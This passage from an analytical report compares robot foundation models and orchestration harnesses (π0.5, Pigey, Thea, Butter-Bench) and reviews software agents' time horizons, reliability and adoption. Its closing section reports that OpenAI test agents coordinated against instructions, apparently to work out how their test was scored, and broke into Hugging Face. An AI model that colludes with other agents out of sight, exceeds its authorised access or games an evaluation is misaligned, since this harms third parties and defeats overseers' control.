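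On four simple tasks, such as putting an eggplant on a plate, π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts. On the other 26 tasks, which required the same kinds of movement but also some thought, it succeeded in 6 of 130, for an overall rate of 16.7%. In one scene with a doll, an eggplant, glue, a cup and a computer mouse, the robot had to pick up something that belongs in ratatouille, something a child would sleep with, or something that could mend a mug. π0.5 failed every time and made nearly the same movement whatever the instruction.

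The overall rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Galanti and colleagues were testing their own method of adding an outside reasoning model to π0.5, and they picked tasks that would expose missing reasoning. With more tasks like the eggplant one, the rate would have been much higher. The contrast between 19 of 20 and 6 of 130 is more informative, because it indicates that π0.5 is weak at understanding the instruction rather than at moving the arm.

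Physical Intelligence's newer model, π0.7, has less of this weakness, at least in the company's own tests. It follows requests such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup" considerably better than π0.5, and better still when it is also given pictures from the world model. It also follows instructions that go against habit, such as putting dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin. Running π0.7 on the 30 tabletop tasks would show how much of the gap one better-trained model can close. That question is close to the central disagreement between the forecast and the rival view.

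The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes Google DeepMind's newest model controlling a humanoid's five-fingered hand to tie knots and seal a plastic bag. These impressive demonstrations show that such movements are possible, but not how often the model fails, which a firm that handles thousands of parcels needs to know.

### The dispute over data

In 2025 the roboticist Ken Goldberg argued that there is vastly less data for training robots than for training language models. Text accumulates on the internet whether or not anyone trains a model on it, but someone has to build and operate a robot to record how its joints move. An hour of recording usually takes at least an hour to collect.

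Developers have responded partly by collecting more data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used over 100,000 hours of real-world robot recordings. By comparison, π0.5 learned from roughly 400 hours of household recordings from mobile robots, as well as data from other robots.

The kind of data may matter more than the amount. In the first stage of π0.5's training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, including fixed arms, laboratory tasks, and captions and questions about web images. When Black and colleagues removed the data from either fixed arms in homes or laboratory robots, performance on household tasks dropped significantly. Removing the web data made no clear difference to those tasks, but it made the robot worse at finding kinds of object it had never handled. Cheaper sources can therefore supply some of the missing robot experience.

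Black and colleagues also varied the number of places where they recorded the mobile robots' data, from 3 to 104, while keeping the number of distinct training samples the same. Performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally rose with the number of places. With 104, the model did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. It did much worse when trained only on the mobile robots' data, even with all 104 places.

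Two experiments with π0.7 suggest that robot models can benefit from varied data, including clumsy attempts. Ai and colleagues sorted laundry-folding recordings by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them. Adding the worse recordings could make the model worse if they weren't labeled for quality, but with labels it kept improving, because it could learn what a clumsy fold looks like without imitating one. In the second experiment, removing the most varied 20% of the robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random 20%. Developers who can use clumsy attempts and failures have far more data than perfect demonstrations alone would provide.

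These results weaken the argument that robots need as much data as language models, but they do not refute Goldberg's point that the data shortage is real. They come from one company and mostly concern household tasks. π0.5's household test scores also count partial progress, so a robot that puts half the dishes in the sink gets about 50%. The results do not show how much more data it would take to raise success on unfamiliar objects from 80% to 99%, the kind of improvement unattended work would require.

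Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, raised a second objection in 2025, arguing that dexterity needs touch, which video lacks. A video of someone tightening a screw shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press, and collecting more video would not supply that information.

π0.5 and π0.7 are partial counterexamples. Their inputs are camera images and the positions of the robot's own joints, without any reading from touch sensors. π0.7 nonetheless peels vegetables, folds shirts and operates an espresso machine. Cameras on the wrists probably help, since they show the gripper and the object from close by. Cloth also deforms visibly, and a shirt survives a clumsy grip.

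All of these robots have simple two-jaw grippers, though, and Brooks's argument is about dexterity like that of the human hand. The comparison with human operators doesn't test his argument either, because the operators were controlling the same grippers remotely. A person folding a shirt with their own hands would be a much harder standard. Touch is most likely to matter in work that depends on feeling a slip or judging a force, such as fitting a bulb into the lamp without cracking it. Touch may not be needed at a desk where robots only sort lamps into bins.

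## Robot experiments with a separate reasoning model

Language models began to choose robot skills in 2022 with SayCan, which combined a model's judgement of which skill would help with an estimate of whether the robot could carry it out (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, *Physical Agentic AI*, 2026). SayCan had no component that judged whether the last skill had worked (Wang, Wang and colleagues, *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, 2026).

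Galanti and colleagues added that judgement in Pigey, a system from July 2026. In their tests on a real robot arm, Claude Opus 4.7, a general vision-language model, directed two existing motor systems without any new training. These were π0.5 and a grasp planner, a program that locates an object, works out how to grip it and plans a collision-free path.

### How Pigey works

1. The reasoning model receives the instruction, a picture from a camera on the robot's wrist, the state of the gripper and a list of objects that a detector has found.
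2. It sets a short subgoal, such as putting the red cup on the plate. For the grasp planner it can name only objects on the list, so it has to decide which of them count as "unsafe" or "vegetarian".
3. It chooses a motor system. Rigid objects on the table go to the grasp planner, while cloth, cables and objects inside a container go to π0.5.
4. After the planner attempts a grasp, a sensor measures how far the gripper has closed, which indicates whether it is holding anything. The reasoning model checks a new picture to confirm that it is the right object. If the planner reports success but the sensor finds an empty gripper, the harness records a failure.
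5. If the grasp failed, the reasoning model looks at the scene again and retries once. After a second failure it switches to π0.5, and if π0.5 makes no progress, it can switch back.
6. The cycle repeats until the reasoning model decides that the task is complete. The harness rejects that decision unless the model has just taken another look.

The motor systems receive only the subgoal, so π0.5 does not need to infer which ingredients belong in ratatouille. In one test, the instruction was to put a doll in a basket, but the doll was under a box. Pigey moved the box, looked again, found the doll and put it in the basket.

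Galanti and colleagues tested Pigey and the grasp planner on the same 30 tabletop tasks as π0.5, again with five attempts at each. On its own, the planner carried out each pick-and-place as a single plan and could not detect a failed grasp.

| Kind of task | Tasks | π0.5 alone | Planner alone | Pigey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple pick-and-place | 4 | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| World knowledge | 4 | 0% | 90% | 100% |
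| Choosing by size, colour or difference | 4 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Several steps | 4 | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| Spatial relations | 4 | 20% | 75% | 100% |
| Obstacles and safety | 4 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Recovery from a disturbance | 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Memory | 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All tasks | 30 | 16.7% | 48.7% | 97.3% |

π0.5 went for the wrong object or a random one in 86 of its 125 failed attempts. Galanti and colleagues attributed another 38 failures to reasoning or planning, and only one to the grasp.

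### Where the improvement comes from

Galanti and colleagues use the term "orchestration gap" for the difference between what motor skills achieve alone and what they achieve under direction. Their experiment does not isolate this gap, because Pigey had two motor systems and each baseline had one. Pigey's rules also send rigid objects to the planner first, so π0.5 may have contributed little on many tasks.

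Choosing whichever of the two motor systems did better on each task, after seeing the scores, would have produced 78 successes in 150 attempts, or 52%. Pigey succeeded in 146. Simply having both systems available therefore can't account for most of the gain, although using both within one task might account for some of it. A cleaner experiment would give the reasoning model only π0.5.

The planner is also a stronger baseline than it sounds, because it uses Gemini Robotics-ER, a vision-language model from Google DeepMind, to find the object that an instruction refers to. It succeeded in 37 of 40 attempts at tasks that required world knowledge or choosing an object by size, colour or difference, while Pigey succeeded in all 40. Pigey's cycle of checking and replanning mattered much more on tasks with several steps, obstacles, disturbances or a need for memory, where Pigey succeeded in 66 of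 70 attempts and the planner in 5.

The choice of tasks also favoured Pigey, since π0.5 has almost no chance of restoring a scene from memory when given the whole request as one command. Pigey's standing instructions included strategies that closely match several tests: looking under the most likely cover when an object is missing, recording where objects were so it can restore them, and trying candidates in order of size until one fits. Galanti and colleagues worded these strategies in general terms, but Pigey would probably do worse on kinds of problem its designers had not anticipated.

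In LIBERO-PRO's simulated tests with moved objects and changed tasks, Pigey's mean success rate was 53.3%, compared with 12.8% for π0.5 and 18.2% for CaP-Agent0, an agent that controls the robot by writing code. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that LIBERO-PRO requires little reasoning, and they attribute the improvement to error recovery and the extra tools. Those tools included hand-written controllers for grasping and placing, so here too Pigey had motor abilities that π0.5 lacked.

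The 53.3% was also the best result from nine settings of seven reasoning models. The other eight ranged from 44.3% to 51.7%, so the choice of reasoner mattered far less than having the tools and the checking cycle. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model specialised for reasoning about physical spaces, scored 48.0%, slightly below the general Gemini 3.1 Pro at 48.7%. These results support using a separate motor system more than using a specialised reasoner. A general model could do all the reasoning, and the system would still be an ensemble because the motor system would be separate.

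### Butter-Bench

Google DeepMind's 2025 robot system divided the work as its newer Gemini Robotics 2 does. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 planned, and a vision-language-action model produced the movements. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents in practical jobs, tested only the planning half in *Butter-Bench* (2025). They used a small wheeled robot so simple that it needs no separate model to produce its movements. The language model could tell it to drive, turn, go to a point on a map, take a photo or message a person.

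Sharrock and colleagues tested five parts of a butter delivery in a home, as well as the complete delivery, with five attempts at each. Three people controlled the same robot through the same commands, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tell which bag holds the butter | 40% | 40% | 100% |
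| Notice that the customer has moved | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the customer takes the butter | 20% | 0% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short moves | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Complete the delivery | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 27% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the six models, succeeding in 12 of 30 attempts. The model trained for physical reasoning succeeded in 8. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that this training had not improved practical judgement, but the evidence is weak because the difference could be due to chance.

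The failures are more informative than the ranking. Models often chose a destination when the straight path to it went through a wall. Claude Opus 4.1 turned to get a better view of the packages, turned too far the other way and then lost track of where it was. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived, then left for its charger six seconds later. No model in any attempt both noticed that the customer had moved and asked where they were.

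These problems may remain despite Pigey's much higher scores. Pigey's arm worked at a fixed table, its instructions described how to handle typical difficulties, and its reasoning model was newer. The models in Butter-Bench date from 2025, so its scores are a poor estimate of what current models can do. Better software could also fix some failures without a better model. For example, a harness could keep the robot from leaving until the customer confirms they have the butter.

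Sharrock and colleagues also disagree with Galanti and colleagues about what limits robots. They argue that the motor model limits demonstrations such as folding clothes and unloading dishwashers, and that the planner will matter more once movement improves. Galanti and colleagues argue that much apparent lack of motor skill is a failure to use existing skill well. Both can be right, since folding a shirt needs difficult movements and little planning, while sorting toys from hazards needs easy movements and a lot of planning.

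### A robot dog and a beach ball

A repeated experiment at Anthropic gives a better idea of how quickly reasoning models are improving. In August 2025, eight researchers with no expertise in robotics split into two teams and tried to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with access to Claude took about half as long as the other, according to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025). Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the job alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

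In the second phase of *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 worked on the programming tasks without human teammates. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the team without it had taken 361 minutes.

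Experienced roboticists would have been faster than these teams, so the ratio of about 19 to 1 exaggerates the model's advantage over professionals. The tasks were also mostly programming: reading the camera and the laser sensor, writing a controller, tracking the dog's position and detecting the ball. Opus 4.7 did them with about a tenth as much code as the team that had used Claude.

Opus 4.7 failed the last task, which was to make the robot dog bring the ball back automatically. Its program got the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, but with too little control. People using the manufacturer's controller could bring the ball back after some practice, by watching it drift and adjusting the next nudge. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked, and Ilie and colleagues think a current Claude model could too, given more time and supporting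 software.

The robot dog experiment shows fast progress in connecting software to a machine but much less progress in skilled movement. The dog came with its own walking controller, so the experiment did not test whether a language model could replace a motor system.

### Knowing whether an action worked

Wang and colleagues built a harness called Thea that checks whether a robot's attempts to handle objects succeed. A program normally returns an exit code that reports success or failure, but closing a gripper produces no such report. After each attempt, a separate vision-language model compares camera images with a short description of success and returns a verdict with a reason. If the reason is that the robot stopped too far from a bottle, the reasoning model can move it closer before retrying. The evaluator is not given the reasoning model's own account of what happened, so that account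 cannot affect the verdict.

Thea also keeps a list of the objects the robot has seen, with their approximate positions and when the robot last saw them. The robot needs this list because it can't see a cup in the kitchen once it has left the room, whereas a programming agent can reread a file at any time.

Wang and colleagues ran their main comparison on a wheeled robot with two arms. The tasks were to put one object in a basket, put every object on the table in the basket, and carry an object from one table to another. They tested each method 20 times on each of the first two tasks and 15 times on the third. Thea had the highest success rate on all three, but its lead was small on the single-object task and larger on the longer tasks. This comparison is better controlled than Pigey's because the coding agent and the SayCan-style planner used the same underlying tools as Thea.

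They then tested the evaluator on 90 moments from recordings of three robots, 30 each from successful, failed and unfinished actions. It judged 93.3% of them correctly. Its only mistakes were to report success for two of the failed actions and four of the unfinished ones. From that accuracy, Wang and colleagues calculate that retries would raise a five-step task's chance of success from 33% to 91% if each attempt at a step works 80% of the time.

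That estimate may be too high, because it leaves out premature stops. The evaluator checks a model such as π0.5 repeatedly while the robot is moving. If it checks an unfinished movement five times and wrongly reports success 13.3% of the time, independently at each check, it will stop the movement early about half the time. Its mistakes probably cluster near the end of a movement, which would reduce the problem. The 13.3% rate is also uncertain, because it is based on only four mistakes. But an evaluator with high average accuracy can still be inadequate when a robot relies on many checks.

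Physical sensors can help identify failed grasps. Pigey's gripper sensor detects an empty hand without interpreting a picture, but it can't detect whether the hand holds the right object. Even with this sensor, Pigey wrongly reported success in two of its four failures on the real robot.

### Steps that cannot be undone

Because a robot can't undo a broken lamp or an injury, Thea takes one action at a time and measures the distance to nearby obstacles before its base moves. Ordinary code can shorten or block the move, and the language model can't override that code. Wang and colleagues leave force limits and safety around people for later work.

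The best evidence for putting such checks outside the language model comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested them on teams of robots. In simulation, a drone searched for an injured person, and a wheeled rover then drove to the spot. GPT-5.4-mini, a small language model, wrote the plan. Liu and colleagues compared four arrangements on 20 missions. Eight of the missions contained a deliberate fault, such as an unavailable robot, a destination outside the permitted area or a corrupted position from the drone.

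| Arrangement | Steps naming real skills with valid inputs | Invalid steps sent to robots | Average planning time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model alone | 51% | 53% | 1.4 s |
| Plus a list of the robots' skills | 96% | 23% | 1.2 s |
| Plus the rules for the mission | 96% | 23% | 2.2 s |
| Plus a program that enforces the rules | 96% | 0% | 3.0 s |

Giving the model more information greatly improved its plans, but writing the mission's rules into its prompt did not reduce the number of invalid steps. When the rules were in the prompt but not enforced, an invalid command was sent in all eight faulty missions and made a robot move in six of them. Some faults would be hard for any planner to avoid. The injured person's position is unknown until the drone finds them, so a plan written beforehand cannot include it. When the position arrived corrupted, the model without enforcement guessed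 one from the surrounding text.

Giving the planner more information also made one kind of mistake harder to detect. In a second test, a humanoid loaded objects onto a four-legged robot. One instruction was to carry a cube to a "rooftop helipad" that was not on the planner's map. The planner with the full list of places sent the robot to a real but wrong location. With less information, it had kept the helipad as the destination, an error that a simple check could catch.

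The fall to 0% is less impressive than it looks because the tested faults broke rules the program was written to enforce. The program would not prevent a dangerous action that nobody had thought to prohibit, and it cannot ensure that a grasp succeeds. When an approved step fails, the system stops and reports the failure instead of recovering. Liu and colleagues ran the second test with simulated responses in place of robots. They made only two trials on real machines, which demonstrate the system but are too few to measure its reliability.

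The result still matters for whether such robots are allowed to operate. An employer or insurer can inspect a short program that forbids the four-legged robot from leaving until it has been loaded, but can't inspect a language model's intentions in the same way.

### Coordinates and hidden physics

An instruction to move 10 centimetres to the left means different things from the viewpoint of a wrist camera, the robot's base and a person facing the robot. *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (Liang, Zhan et al., 2026) explains that physical commands depend on the robot's shape, sensors, control method and coordinate frame (the reference point and directions it uses to measure positions). Changing a gripper can therefore disrupt a model that learned to control the old one.

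Thea handles this with a document for each robot that lists its size, reach, ways of moving and camera positions. Wang and colleagues used the same central harness on three robots, but each robot also needed its own tools. The main success rates come from only one of the robots.

Liang and colleagues propose a cleaner division, in which a reasoning model would state the intended change, such as the lamp standing upright in the repair bin, and a physical harness would translate it into commands for a particular machine. A firm could then replace a robot arm without retraining the reasoning model, but Liang and colleagues present this as a design hypothesis that still needs testing.

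Cameras also miss properties that determine what an action will do. In *Physically Viable World Models*, Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) built simulated scenes that look nearly alike but differ in weight, friction or the thickness of a liquid. For example, a ball hits a tower of blocks that could be wood or steel, or a robot pours a liquid that could be thin like water or thick like honey. Vision-language models, video generators and a model that predicts compressed states all made physical mistakes, including plans that looked plausible but would not work.

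Thorpe and colleagues propose that an orchestrator choose the simplest adequate physical model for each question, such as one that includes friction for a grasp or viscosity for pouring. They worked through examples by hand but describe choosing the parts automatically as the central open problem. A less ambitious solution at the returns desk would be to weigh each lamp before lifting it.

### Slow decisions

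The enforced planner took 3 seconds on average in Liu and colleagues' simulation. In that time, a motor model such as π0.7 starts 6 to 10 new chunks of movement. A remote reasoner is therefore too slow to respond when a lamp starts to slip, so the motor model has to react by itself.

Pigey makes 3 to 15 calls to its reasoning model in each attempt. If each call took 3 seconds, the arm would spend 9 to 45 seconds waiting. That might be acceptable for sorting returned lamps overnight, but it would seriously slow a fast packing line. Galanti and colleagues list delay and cost among Pigey's limitations, and Wang and colleagues say that Thea does not yet act in real time.

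A smaller model running on the robot would shorten the delay. Sharrock and colleagues note that the robot company Figure uses a reasoning model of only 7 billion parameters. Quality may drop only modestly for some jobs. In Pigey's simulated tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 47.7%, while Opus 4.7, a larger and more expensive model, scored 53.3%. Those tests required little reasoning, though, so the gap could be wider on harder tasks.

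### Whether one model could do both jobs

For now, general language models need help with movement. Anthropic found that its models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. The CaP-X team, which is behind CaP-Agent0, reached a similar view from its work on coding agents. According to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*, the team proposes using coding agents for planning and recovery, and vision-language-action models for fine movement.

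These findings favour ensembles over a language model working alone. They are weaker evidence against a single model that both reasons and controls the robot, because a motor model could learn to reason. Wang and colleagues expect future robot models to learn to choose tools, report failure and retry, which a general language model now does for them. Galanti and colleagues suggest using records of Pigey's successful attempts to train smaller orchestrators or improve the motor models. Physical Intelligence has already done something similar by training π0.7 on attempts by its specialist models.

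Ensembles could therefore produce the training data for the models that replace them. The records would have to be accurate, because a motor model trained on failures recorded as successes would learn to repeat them.

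## Software agents in use: reliability, adoption and incidents

Agents already do paid work in software, so the evidence on this half of the forecast goes beyond laboratory tests.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, which METR publishes for leading models. METR tests models on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR hired skilled people to do them and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It then runs a model in a harness six times on each task, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

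METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can keep going. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* blurs this distinction by reporting that Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours.

The first five figures in the table come from Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

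| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | Released 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | Released December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Added to METR's chart May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. But each doubling does not represent the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. The models found tasks that take people 30 minutes hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the human time. The tenfold rise in the horizon from GPT-4 to o1 fell mostly between 2 and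 30 minutes. The eighteenfold rise from o1 to Opus 4.6 fell outside that range, so it is more impressive.

METR needs tasks long enough for a model to fail often in order to find the task length at which it fails half the time. Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks, and as Lee notes, the confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos Preview's result of "at least 16 hours" is therefore a lower limit, and its true horizon could be much longer.

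In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a chart based on 50% success doesn't address reliability at all, and that the same tasks would still challenge Mythos Preview if METR required 80% or 95% success. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the model's time horizon at 80% success at about 4 hours.

A simple version of METR's curve passes through both values. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of a task, the chance of success is

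h / (h + t).

With h at 16 hours, an agent completes a 4-hour task 80% of the time. A firm that needs 95% success could hand over tasks of up to about 50 minutes, and one that needs 99% could hand over tasks of up to about 10 minutes. These last two figures are only illustrative, since the curve may have a different shape near 100%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

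Retrying helps less than these percentages suggest. METR reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A second attempt can help only on the tasks with mixed results.

Each of these horizons is for a single model in a harness. Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to code interpreters, verification and better harnesses rather than larger models. If he is right, much of the progress came from better tools around a single model, which fits the rival view better than the forecast.

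### From tests to real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program can score them, but much office work has neither advantage. METR acknowledges that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when judged on the overall quality of their work instead of by an automatic check.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newer measurements. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical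 arguments.

OpenAI publishes success rates for agents on its own researchers' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November, estimates how often agents completed tasks without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains for seven months, but the October rates are still low for unsupervised work. On the curve for a 16-hour horizon, a model would complete about 84% of three-hour tasks and 73% of six-hour ones. The comparison is rough because the models differ and METR's hired testers lacked an insider's knowledge of the project. A task that took them three hours might take an insider much less time.

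Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. The time spent finding those mistakes also offsets any time the agent saves.

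In the earlier data, from January to July, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

Naam estimates from company data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He compares both figures with task lengths projected from general capability scores, which are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times Google's. An expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, so background knowledge could explain most of the gap but would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

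The mix of tasks may also have changed. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, relays OpenAI's warning that staff may give agents different work as the models improve. If they hand over harder tasks, the success rate will understate progress. The same report puts agent use at 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5, with an agent workday defined as eight hours of continuous running. Fortune (2026) described an earlier figure of more than three agent workdays as "research output", but running time includes failed attempts and work that nobody uses.

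### Working through a computer screen

Many office programs have no convenient way for an agent to send a structured request, so the agent must click and type as a person would. *OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark from June 2026, tests this skill on 108 professional tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. It reports an average of over 250 agent steps per task, compared with fewer than 30 in the first version. Most tasks require the agent to carry information between at least two programs or services.

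The best system at launch fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. An agent can fail this often even if it gets nearly every step right. If a task took 250 steps and any mistake caused failure, a 20.6% completion rate would correspond to about 99.4% success per step. Completing 90% of the tasks would require about 99.96% per step, or roughly one fifteenth as many errors. Agents can correct some mistakes, so their actual error rate per step is probably higher than this calculation implies.

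*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists the kinds of failure that the benchmark's creators examined. Agents lost track of constraints or intermediate information, missed parts of the computer's state that were not on screen, and failed to verify their work. Most of these are problems of memory and checking, and a better harness might fix some of them without a second model.

Later scores on the same benchmark can look much higher because they give partial credit. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) explains that the binary score counts a task only if the agent gets full marks, while the partial score averages the marks over all 108 tasks. An agent that completed 80% of every task would have a partial score of 80% and a binary score of zero. The binary score is more useful to a customer who needs a completed tax form.

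That study's agent could type commands directly into the operating system, while the main official baselines at launch typically used only the screen, mouse and keyboard. The study also used the same model, qwen3.7-plus, to do the tasks, simulate the user and help grade the results, so the grader may share some of the agent's mistakes. The 20.6% result is several months old and predates GPT-6 Astra, so it is a starting point for this benchmark rather than an estimate of what agents could do in December.

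### Large groups of agents

Software companies now run many agents at once. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust with about 50 workflows, each a planned series of agent tasks. He was the only engineer supervising the work. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that he works for Anthropic and used an unreleased version of its model Claude Fable 5 for "much of" the job.

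Sumner says that Anthropic's coding product Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since a 17 June release, that it starts 10% faster on Linux, and that hardly anyone otherwise noticed the change. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, examined his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number newer than any regular public release. This supports the claim that Anthropic shipped the new version, but does not show how many faults the port introduced.

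Porting a program suits a group of agents because the old version defines what the new one should do, and the agents can translate many parts at the same time. Teams did well on this kind of divisible work in controlled experiments. Agents designing a new product would have less to check their work against.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents run at a time on one of its internal platforms. This is evidence that a company can run agents on a very large scale, but the agents could equally be doing 30,000 separate jobs or collaborating on one. Most of them probably work alone or in small groups, because the overhead of exchanging messages rises quickly with group size.

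Neither case is good evidence for ensembles. Copies of one general model did much of the work on Bun, and Anthropic counted agents rather than models. Perplexity Computer, which uses 19 models, is a clearer commercial example of combining different models.

METR, an outside evaluator, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Anthropic's staff told METR that they mainly use the models as assistants and that fully autonomous contributions still matter less.

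According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence behind this estimate that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The measure also covers well-defined tasks, where models improve fastest. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which finds that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that computing power was not the cause, so the two analyses disagree at least in part.

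### Adoption by firms

Use of agents outside AI companies is growing but uneven. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in August 2026 that 40% of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, meaning they had moved beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that the underlying survey ran online from 4 May to 8 June and drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations. Respondents came from different industries, functions and levels of seniority, and 36% worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

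That makes about 620 people from large organisations, so the 40% has a sampling error of roughly four percentage points either way. The rise from 27% is probably too large to be due to chance. A bigger uncertainty is that people who answer an online survey about AI may work at firms that use it more than most, and employees of the same firm may disagree about whether the firm is "scaling" anything.

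The figures for particular kinds of work are much lower. Across organisations of all sizes, 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering. Manufacturing came last at 3%. A firm counts towards the 40% even if it has agents in only one department, so it may use them little in most of its work.

The effect on profits has not grown with adoption. In the 2026 survey, 37% of respondents said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax. The figure was 39% the year before, according to IT Brief Australia, and most of those respondents put the effect at a small share of earnings. The two-point difference could easily be chance. Eight in ten respondents in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) nonetheless say AI has made them more productive.

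Both answers could be accurate. Finishing a report an hour earlier raises profits only if the firm sells more or spends less as a result, and new software also costs money. The earnings question covers all AI, not just agents, so it can't show whether agents pay for themselves. The answers do suggest that many firms are expanding their use before seeing a financial return, and some may stop if none appears.

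Agent use also remains concentrated in software engineering. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its products and found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls agents made through its public API. The share could be lower elsewhere, because Anthropic's customers may include an unusual number of programmers. But the pattern fits McKinsey's results, in which software and information work were well ahead of manufacturing.

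Software agents already do some kinds of programming and information work competently, usually with people checking the results, and large firms have begun to use them widely. The forecast's claim that specialised models will share this work has much less support.

### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of agents coordinating was unauthorised. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation from each other, but METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

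The incident is evidence that agents can share information and pursue a common aim without an orchestrator assigning the work. It is weaker evidence that coordination makes agents more capable, because nobody ran the same test with agents that could not communicate. About 500 of the agents did not join in. The incident took place entirely in software, and the number of agents is no reason to think they were specialised models with different functions.

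In the opinion article *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, Gebru and Bender (2026) argue that the year's AI hacking incidents were security failures, and that talk of "runaway" models shifts responsibility from the companies to their products. Their criticism is compatible with the evidence of coordination. Poor security can explain how the agents reached systems outside the test, but not why hundreds of them worked together once they could.

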